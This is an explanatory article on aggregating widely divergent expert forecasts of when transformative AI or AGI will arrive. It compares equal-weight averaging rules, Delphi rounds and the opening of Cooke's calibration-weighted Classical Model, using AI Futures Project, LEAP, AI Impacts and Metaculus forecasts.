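# Combining widely divergent expert AI timelines: calibration weighting, Delphi rounds and equal-weight averaging

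## How far apart are expert forecasts of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast, given as probabilities over years, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Officials who draft safety rules and funders who choose research projects need some estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, because a rule that takes five years to write is of little use if the technology arrives in two.

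Experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. In November 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. That spring, a large expert panel's median forecast for a broader milestone was 2050. A planner can pick one expert, combine the forecasts, or prepare for several dates.

Nuclear engineers, volcanologists, ecologists and climate scientists also face decisions that depend on uncertain quantities, with scarce data and experts who disagree. They use structured expert judgment, a documented procedure for eliciting probabilities from experts and combining them. Before such a procedure can help with AI timelines, we need to know how large the disagreement is and what it consists of.

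### Three forecasts of the same event

Headlines usually give a date and leave out the probability. Experts in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and someone who puts the chance at 5% could agree with that as readily as someone who puts it at 60%. A probability distribution over years removes the ambiguity, because the forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the possible arrival years and the possibility that the event never happens.

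In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution for when a milestone they call Automated Coder will arrive. They define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

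Those three dates are quantiles, the dates by which Lifland thinks arrival has a stated probability. The 50% quantile is the median, the date by which Lifland thinks arrival is as likely as not. A cumulative curve shows the chance of arrival by each year. Lifland's rises forty percentage points in the two and a half years after June 2027, then takes more than forty years to rise another forty. Such a long tail would pull the average date far beyond the median, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

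Daniel Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. The three colleagues' 10% quantiles are within five months of each other and their medians within 26 months, but their 90% quantiles are more than forty years apart. They nearly agree on how soon the milestone could come but disagree widely on how long it might take if the fast route fails.

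The same group's forecasts also changed quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The update gave several reasons, mainly faster growth in the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

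In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

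The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI. The group took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group's simpler extrapolations, and a version of its main model adjusted to fit the new estimate, gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. It published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Because the new estimate was so unlikely under the August forecast, that forecast was probably too narrow, and readers have some reason to widen the new one as well, in both directions.

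### The LEAP panel and the chance that AGI never comes

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a much larger group in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The institute recruited 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Since June 2025 it has surveyed them in monthly waves, alongside members of the public and superforecasters (people with high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Respondents explain their forecasts in writing, and in the first three waves they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

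On many questions the organisers ask each person for several quantiles, which lets them separate each forecaster's uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. Across the questions of the first three waves, uncertainty within forecasters made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them made up 51%. Experts disagreed sharply on some questions. For example, the top quarter thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people differed little as groups, so profession did not explain the spread.

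*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, collected in LEAP's eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert's forecast for the date was 2050, with 25% and 75% quantiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

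It is easy to read 2050 as the year of even odds, and it isn't. The date is a conditional forecast: it holds on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts put 20% on the opposite. Write *p* for the chance of arrival before 2100 and *G(t)* for the chance of arrival by year *t* given that it arrives before 2100. The plain, unconditional chance of arrival by year *t* is then

$$F(t) = p \times G(t).$$

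For 2050, that gives 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% when *G(t)* is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 by linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The superforecasters' date of 2047 also corresponds to a 40% probability.

These figures are rough because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The product is exact only if the experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, in exactly the same order, which seems a fair approximation but no more. The remaining 20% combines the experts' chance that AGI never comes with their chance that it comes in the next century, and the two amount to much the same for a planner with a thirty-year horizon.

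The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 shows a typical expert's uncertainty about the date and does not include disagreement between experts. If the panel disagrees about AGI as much as it did about the earlier questions, a distribution for the whole panel would be considerably wider.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Two November 2026 interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel provide the clearest comparison between named people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo talked with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed the probability that an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's probability at about 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself gave a slightly lower estimate of 10–20% over the next three years, and his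 median for full automation was 2040.

In the other interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if AI development does not slow down.

The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls between these and LEAP. In February 2026 it was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities.

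| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Stated condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AGI, robotics included | none | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI in all non-physical occupations | arrival before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | the same | arrival before 2100 (80% likely) | 50% by 2047 |
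| Kokotajlo (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | fastest feasible development | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | fastest feasible development | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | fastest feasible development | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
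| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | likely in 2027 |
| Christiano (Patel) | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | no slowing down | one in three within a year |
| Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, AI beyond any human expert | none | about 20% before 2029 |
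| Kokotajlo (Patel) | November 2026 | the same | none | over 50% before 2029 |

### Why the dates differ

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher needs to do only one job, inside one company, at whatever cost the company will bear, whereas LEAP's AGI must be on sale, cheap enough, and good at every desk job. Even one forecaster's dates vary with the milestone. Kokotajlo's August median was November 2027 for Automated Coder and roughly a year later for the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a larger gap in a survey of published AI researchers, whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

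The definition of a milestone can vary even within one document. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in a footnote as a system that beats the top human performance on most non-physical tasks, but its main text requires only the 90th percentile. AGI also differs from transformative AI. LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, and experts on average gave 35% to the top two levels of its scale, a "technology of the millennium" such as the industrial revolution and a "technology of the epoch" such as the rise of humans. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of that gap arises because the first number is a mean and the second comes from medians, but some experts may well expect an upheaval on that scale from systems that fall short of LEAP's definition of AGI.

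Conditions pull dates apart too. The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast AI could go if nobody deliberately holds it back. LEAP asked its experts for the date they actually expect, so anyone who foresees regulation, a war over chip factories or a voluntary pause has already allowed for it. Converting one sort of forecast into the other takes two more numbers:

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{by } t \mid \text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{by } t \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown}).$$

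If someone accepts Christiano's one in three as the probability without a slowdown, thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives the same outcome a 5% chance if one happens, their overall probability is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 25%. A slowdown is plausible, since more than half the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in November (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026) favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore publish different dates because they expect different political responses.

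After these corrections, real disagreement remains about the same event. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead share a milestone, a condition, an employer and most of a computer model, yet the 90% quantiles of their August forecasts are forty years apart. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who work in different places, disagree mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, better AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, the resulting systems find still better ways, and the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it dies out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks companies will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects present weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data that models need, to disappear soon afterwards.

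Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, definitions explain some of the disagreement, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Their review doesn't measure this disagreement, so the AI Futures quantiles are better evidence of its size. Those quantiles show that forecasts of one well-defined event differ modestly at the near end and vastly at the far end.

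Averaging LEAP's 2050 with the AI Futures Project's 2027 would combine answers to two different questions. Any sensible combination needs forecasts of the same milestone, under the same condition, made at about the same time. Two sets of AI forecasts come close to this. The survey of AI authors covered thousands of researchers, according to 80,000 Hours, but it dates from 2023. LEAP's panel is much smaller and answered in spring 2026.

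### Three ways to combine experts

The simplest way to combine such forecasts is equal weighting, usually through a linear pool, which is the arithmetic average of the probabilities that experts give to the same year or event. With Kokotajlo's "over 50%" taken as 50% and Erdil's figure as 20%, the linear pool gives a 35% probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The method needs no information about the experts beyond their forecasts, so it is easy to apply and hard to manipulate after the fact, but it gives careless forecasters as much influence as careful ones.

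Performance weighting, also called calibration weighting, gives more weight to experts who do better on a test. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. The analyst asks each expert for quantiles on a set of test questions, before or alongside the real ones, then scores how narrow the expert's ranges are and whether they contain the true answers as often as they should. These scores determine the weights, and an expert whose ranges keep missing can get a weight of zero.

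In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons, and then estimate again. The organiser may repeat this for several rounds and usually takes the median or mean of the last one. Anonymity is meant to keep a senior or forceful member from swaying the others, and the feedback lets people correct a misread question or take account of a fact that only one of them knew.

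Performance weighting depends on its test questions, which practitioners call seed questions. A seed question comes from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answer, or soon will, while the experts do not. For example, a volcanologist might estimate how many days of tremor preceded a past eruption whose records the analyst holds. Analysts use these questions to judge how far to trust an expert's stated probabilities on the question they want to forecast, so a good seed question requires the same kind of judgement as that one.

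AI timelines lack obvious calibration questions. Transformative AI has no past instances to ask about, whereas a volcano has a history of eruptions. Facts about past AI progress, such as benchmark scores and chip prices, are public, so testing leading experts on them would mostly measure memory or the ability to look things up. Questions about next year's progress do get answers, but an expert could be excellent at predicting next year's benchmark scores and poor at judging whether a feedback loop in AI research will take off. A good record in other subjects is also an unreliable guide. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, who have a strong record in geopolitics, underestimated eighteen months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Sarma and colleagues list the absence of resolved forecasts for calibration among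 the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, an analyst has very little basis for weighting Erdil against Kokotajlo.

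## What happens when divergent forecasts are averaged with equal weights?

An analyst who gives every expert equal weight still has to choose whether to average probabilities or dates, and which type of average to use. These choices can double or halve the panel's probability for a given year when forecasts are decades apart, but they hardly matter when forecasts are close together.

### Four averages of the same panel

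Suppose that *n* experts each draw a curve, and write $F_i(t)$ for expert *i*'s probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*. The linear pool fixes a year and takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

$$F_{\text{pool}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The median also fixes a year, but it takes the middle probability and ignores how far away the others are:

$$F_{\text{med}}(t) = \operatorname{median}\{F_1(t), \dots, F_n(t)\}.$$

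The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 80% becomes 4 (four to one on). It multiplies the experts' odds, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$\frac{F_{\text{geo}}(t)}{1-F_{\text{geo}}(t)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the years. If $Q_i(u)$ is the year by which expert *i* gives arrival a probability of *u*, then

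$$Q_{\text{avg}}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(u).$$

All four rules give each expert the same weight. To see how far apart they can land, take a fictional panel in which expert A gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2030, expert B gives 20% and expert C gives 1%. The linear pool is 101/3, or 33.7%, and the median is 20%. For the geometric mean, the odds are 4, 0.25 and 1/99. A and B cancel out exactly, so the product is 1/99, its cube root is about 0.216, and the combined probability is 17.8%. (Quantile averaging needs dates from each expert, so a single probability is not enough for it.)

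The rules also differ in what they do when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | C says 1% | C says 0.1% | C says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.7% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.8% | 9.1% | 0% |

When C's forecast drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool barely changes, the median stays the same, and the geometric mean of odds falls by about half. If any one expert forecasts zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others forecast.

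Each rule fits a different explanation of why the experts disagree. The linear pool is right if one of the three experts has the correct view and the analyst has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds, which averages their logarithms, makes sense if all three are reading the same evidence, each with some error. The median suits an analyst who suspects that some of the panel's numbers are careless but doesn't know whose.

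Another rule is to multiply the odds without taking the root, which would put the panel at 1%. This would be the right method if A, B and C each held separate, independent evidence and had all started from even odds. But people who forecast AI mostly read the same benchmark charts and papers, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence several times.

The August 2026 forecasts of Automated Coder by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead provide a real example, since they share a milestone and a condition. Quantile averaging puts the combined 10%, 50% and 90% dates at February 2027, December 2028 and May 2050. Taking the median date at each level gives January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, which are Halstead's own dates because Halstead is in the middle at every level. The two methods give similar dates here, but if Lifland had put the 90% date at 2170 instead of 2070, the average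 would have moved 33 years later and the median would not have changed. These nine dates aren't enough to calculate the linear pool, because the analyst would have to guess the shape of each forecaster's curve between the stated points.

### When the experts' dates do not overlap

Two fictional experts, D and E, give forecasts that don't overlap. D spreads probability evenly from 2027 to 2031, and E spreads it evenly from 2040 to 2080. The linear pool puts half the probability on D's four years and half on E's forty, with none in between. A planner who sees it can tell that the panel is split between two timelines.

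Quantile averaging produces a single even spread of probability. D's quantiles are 2027 + 4*u* and E's are 2040 + 40*u*, so their average is 2033.5 + 22*u*, which runs from 2033.5 to 2055.5. About 30% of the probability (6.5 of the 22 years) falls between 2033.5 and 2040, years that both experts ruled out. The average gives no probability to any of D's range or to the years after 2055.5, to which E gave 61%.

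Multiplying the forecasts works worse. If the analyst multiplies D's and E's probabilities for each year, every product is zero because at least one of them gave that year zero probability, so the result can't be rescaled to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of odds on the cumulative curves also fails. Before 2031, E's zero forces the result to 0%, and after 2040, D's certainty forces it to 100%. Between those dates, D's odds are infinite and E's are zero, so their product is undefined.

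For D and E, the linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean date, the middle of 2044, but the standard deviation is 17.5 years in the linear pool and 6.4 years in the quantile average. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates, so disagreement between experts adds to the uncertainty in the result.

Statisticians disagree about whether the narrower result is better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that the quantile average is always narrower. In their comparison using economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average scored better, both when the linear pool was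 too narrow and when it was too wide.

Roger Cooke, who devised the Classical Model, argued the opposite about a decade later, in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. The slope of the averaged quantile curve at probability *u* is the average of the experts' slopes, and each slope is one divided by that expert's density, the probability per year at that point. Quantile averaging therefore takes the harmonic mean of densities:

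$$f_{\text{avg}}\big(Q_{\text{avg}}(u)\big) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{f_i(Q_i(u))}\right)^{-1}.$$

With D at 1/4 per year and E at 1/40, the formula gives 1/22, the even spread computed above. It combines densities from different years, so the rule merges D's view of 2029 with E's view of 2060. Cooke's empirical objection is more damaging. He reanalysed 49 expert studies that had included test questions, combining the experts in each study by both methods. In more than half of the studies, the true answers fell outside the quantile average's ranges so often that a standard test at the 5% level rejected its probabilities as inaccurate. The same test rejected the linear pool in only a handful.

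The two results probably differ because they come from different kinds of expert. Economists who forecast next year's inflation get feedback every quarter, and their disagreements are small and look like noise, which averaging the numbers cancels. Cooke's panels estimated unfamiliar quantities, and individual experts on such panels tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Quantile averaging preserves that overconfidence, whereas the linear pool widens the range whenever the experts disagree.

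AI timelines look more like Cooke's case. Erdil and Kokotajlo's dispute over a software-only singularity reflects different theories rather than noise around a shared model, so a date halfway between their forecasts could be one that neither theory supports.

### Should an extreme forecast count for more?

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, made the best-known case for the geometric mean of odds in a 2021 post, *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*, and later ones. One of his arguments is that an arithmetic mean discards information. An expert who says 0.1% makes a much stronger claim than one who says 1%, but the linear pool in the table above is nearly the same for either forecast.

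Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their forecasts, provided they agree on the strength of the evidence. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. Suppose everyone on the fictional panel agrees that a new result is twice as likely if AI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert doubles their odds, so A moves to 88.9%, B to 33.3% and C to 2%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 30.2%, and so does doubling the odds of the old combined forecast of 17.8%. With the linear pool, combining the updated forecasts gives 41.4%, but updating the combined forecast gives 50.4%.

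The linear pool can reasonably be defended as representing the belief that one of the three forecasters is right. On that reading, the new result is evidence about who is right as well as about the event. A expected the result more than C did, so A's weight should rise. Adjusting the weights to 1.8, 1.2 and 1.01 (before rescaling) gives a combined updated forecast of 50.4%, which removes the inconsistency. The problem comes from resetting everyone to equal weights after each piece of news, as a survey does when it asks the same panel again a year later.

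The main objection to the geometric mean is practical. Extreme forecasts strongly affect the result, and people's extreme probabilities are often their worst ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds the theory appealing but thinks the rule is advisable only if the extreme numbers can be taken at face value. A respondent who enters 0.1% in a survey has not necessarily weighed it against 1%, yet the difference would halve the fictional panel's answer. One remedy is to cap the extremes, for instance by treating anything below 10% as 10%. If C's 1% becomes 10%, the geometric mean rises from 17.8% to 32.5%, close to the linear pool's 33.7%. But the analyst has to choose the cap, and that choice then largely determines the result.

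### The AI Impacts survey: 2047, 2073 or 2116

The largest set of expert AI timelines shows how much these choices matter in practice. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025. Adamczewski reanalysed the same answers.

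The researchers asked the timing question in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half estimated its probability within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts also described full automation in two ways. One version asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is made of tasks, the answers ought to be about the same.

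| Question | Median answer, fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) | Median answer, fixed horizons |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

When asked about tasks, respondents who supplied dates gave machines a 50% chance of doing them all within 20 years, and those who supplied probabilities gave the same chance within 40. Asking about occupations instead changed the answers even more. Among respondents who supplied probabilities, the median gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years but a 10% chance of doing every occupation within 50. The occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but neither difference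 seems large enough to explain the gap. It seems that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording partly shaped their answers.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points. It then took the linear pool of these curves, which gave a median of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations (Adamczewski's summary table has 2110 for occupations).

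A curve with two parameters generally can't pass through three points, so the fits distort some people's answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski traced the worst cases to the team's measure of fit, which treats a gap of five percentage points near 99% as no more serious than one near 50%. He refitted everyone's answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined distribution hardly moved. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones didn't shift the total much in any direction.

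The averaging rule mattered much more. Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, weighted their answers equally, and took the median respondent instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He rates the impact of switching from mean to median as high, and his confidence that it is an improvement as very low.

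He is right to be unsure, because for every milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, and so gives the more confident forecast. The 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date in either of the original linear pools (2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations). Unlike the median, the linear pool accounts for respondents who think full automation may take many centuries or may never come.

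Adamczewski suspected, but hadn't proved, that taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. This holds for an odd number of experts whose curves rise steadily. It fails for an even number, where the usual practice is to average the two middle answers. For D and E, averaging the probabilities gives the linear pool and averaging the years gives the quantile average, and the two curves are very different. With thousands of respondents, the two middle answers are usually close together, so the problem mostly disappears.

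Respondents are also split on occupations in a way that no single curve can show. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If 51% of a panel answer near 0% and 49% near 100%, the median is near 0%. If a few per cent of the panel then changed their minds, the median would jump to near 100%, while the linear pool would move by only a few points. He found no such split for tasks, but even there the range is more informative than the middle. With the two wordings combined, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

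Two of the rules broke down entirely. Quantile averaging fails because forecast dates can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily late, so a handful of very late dates determines the result. Among respondents who gave dates for all tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years.

The geometric mean of odds failed because of forecasts at 0% and 100%. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from one or the other, and a good number of respondents had entered exactly those values. A single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and the result is undefined if a panel includes both. Adamczewski tried capping the extremes at different levels and found that the geometric mean came to resemble the linear pool when he capped forecasts at about 10%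 and 90%. He counted this against the linear pool, since it amounts to disbelieving anyone who is more than 90% sure, although the survey itself asked for dates at 10% and 90%. The result could also count in the linear pool's favour, because scepticism about forecasts of 0.1% and 99.9% seems fair if respondents' answers can shift by twenty years with the wording of the question.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

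All of these answers also date from 2023, before the first reasoning models and before AI agents took over much of the programming at AI companies. The LEAP experts knew of both developments when they answered in 2026, but their question was defined differently, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show how much opinion has moved. The 2023 data are now most useful for testing averaging rules, because they include so many answers and anyone can rerun the calculation.

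### How crowd averages do on questions that resolve

There is a mathematical reason to expect a linear pool to do respectably. Score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that low scores are good. This is the Brier score. If $\bar p$ is the average of the experts' probabilities, then

$$(\bar p - x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

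The pool's score equals the average expert's score minus the spread of the forecasts. Lower scores are better, so the pool always beats the average expert, and by more when the experts disagree more. For the fictional panel, if AI arrives by 2030, the average expert scores 0.553 and the pool scores 0.440. If it doesn't, the average expert scores 0.227 and the pool scores 0.113.

That guarantee still allows the pool to score badly. If AI does arrive, the pool scores 0.440, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50%, and worse than expert A's 0.04. Whether a crowd forecasts well depends on who is in it and what the question is, and only a record of resolved questions can show whether it does.

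The largest such record comes from a study by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in October 2026 after circulating as a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms over ten years. People trade contracts for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, trade with play money on Manifold, and submit probabilities on Metaculus. The questions covered twelve domains, from elections to technology, and ran from hours to years.

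Gilead's team found that the platforms' forecasts were calibrated over the whole collection, meaning that events they put at 70% happened about 70% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate closer to the date mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

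Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan a particular day. The preprint's abstract suggested that the future may be statistically knowable earlier than people assume. The summary of the published version, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is more cautious. It describes the forecasts as informative in aggregate and warns of systematic errors in "highly consequential areas".

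The platforms gave election events probabilities that were too low, and gave technological events, military conflicts and international relations probabilities that were too high. The bias on technology questions may not hold for AI, where Todd found that forecasters have lately erred in the other direction, so it does not necessarily justify discounting the Metaculus crowd's even odds of AGI by 2033. Most questions on these platforms also close within months, so a calibrated record on them gives little support to a forecast about 2050.

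The study is also not strictly a test of equal weighting, because three of its four platforms are markets, where prices move with the money behind them and confident or wealthy traders have more influence. Polls of forecasters are more like a survey of AI experts. Apart from the *PNAS* paper, the most direct comparison of markets and polls comes from geopolitics. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned forecasters to one or the other. In the polls, people gave probabilities, updated them as often as they liked and learned their scores soon after each question closed. The best polls often matched or beat the markets, but only when the researchers combined the answers with the best algorithms, which do much more than take a plain average.

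Results for disease forecasts show that a crowd's record in one field doesn't transfer safely to another. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports a very good reliability score of 0.0015 for a polled crowd, with forecasts grouped into steps of five percentage points. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so 0.0015 is equivalent to a typical gap of about four points. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that simple baseline forecasts beat prediction markets, and noted that traders are self-selected and usually lack training in epidemiology. The two results are compatible, since a crowd can be well calibrated and still be less accurate than a simple baseline.

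Who is included in the average may matter more than how it is calculated. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds markets and polls equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and advises managers to rely on small, select crowds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament for AI forecasting bots and scores teams of them against ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, with zero meaning a tie. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question, which is not statistically different from a tie with the professionals, while the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

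An open tournament surely attracts more weak entries than a panel of invited AI researchers, so the same cut might improve the panel's average less. But leaving out 264 bots is already a form of weighting, since it gives ten bots a weight of one tenth each and the others zero. The organisers could do this only because they had scores to rank the bots by.

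## How does calibration weighting turn test answers into weights?

Unlike the Metaculus bots, experts on a panel rarely have existing scores, so Cooke's Classical Model scores them during the study. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the study's target questions and for a set of seed questions, usually about ten or more.

### Scoring the seed answers

Three quantiles split the possible values into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The analyst counts how many of the *N* true answers landed in each range and divides by *N* to get the observed shares $s_1, \dots, s_4$. The relative entropy measures how far these lie from the expected shares $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$:

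$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

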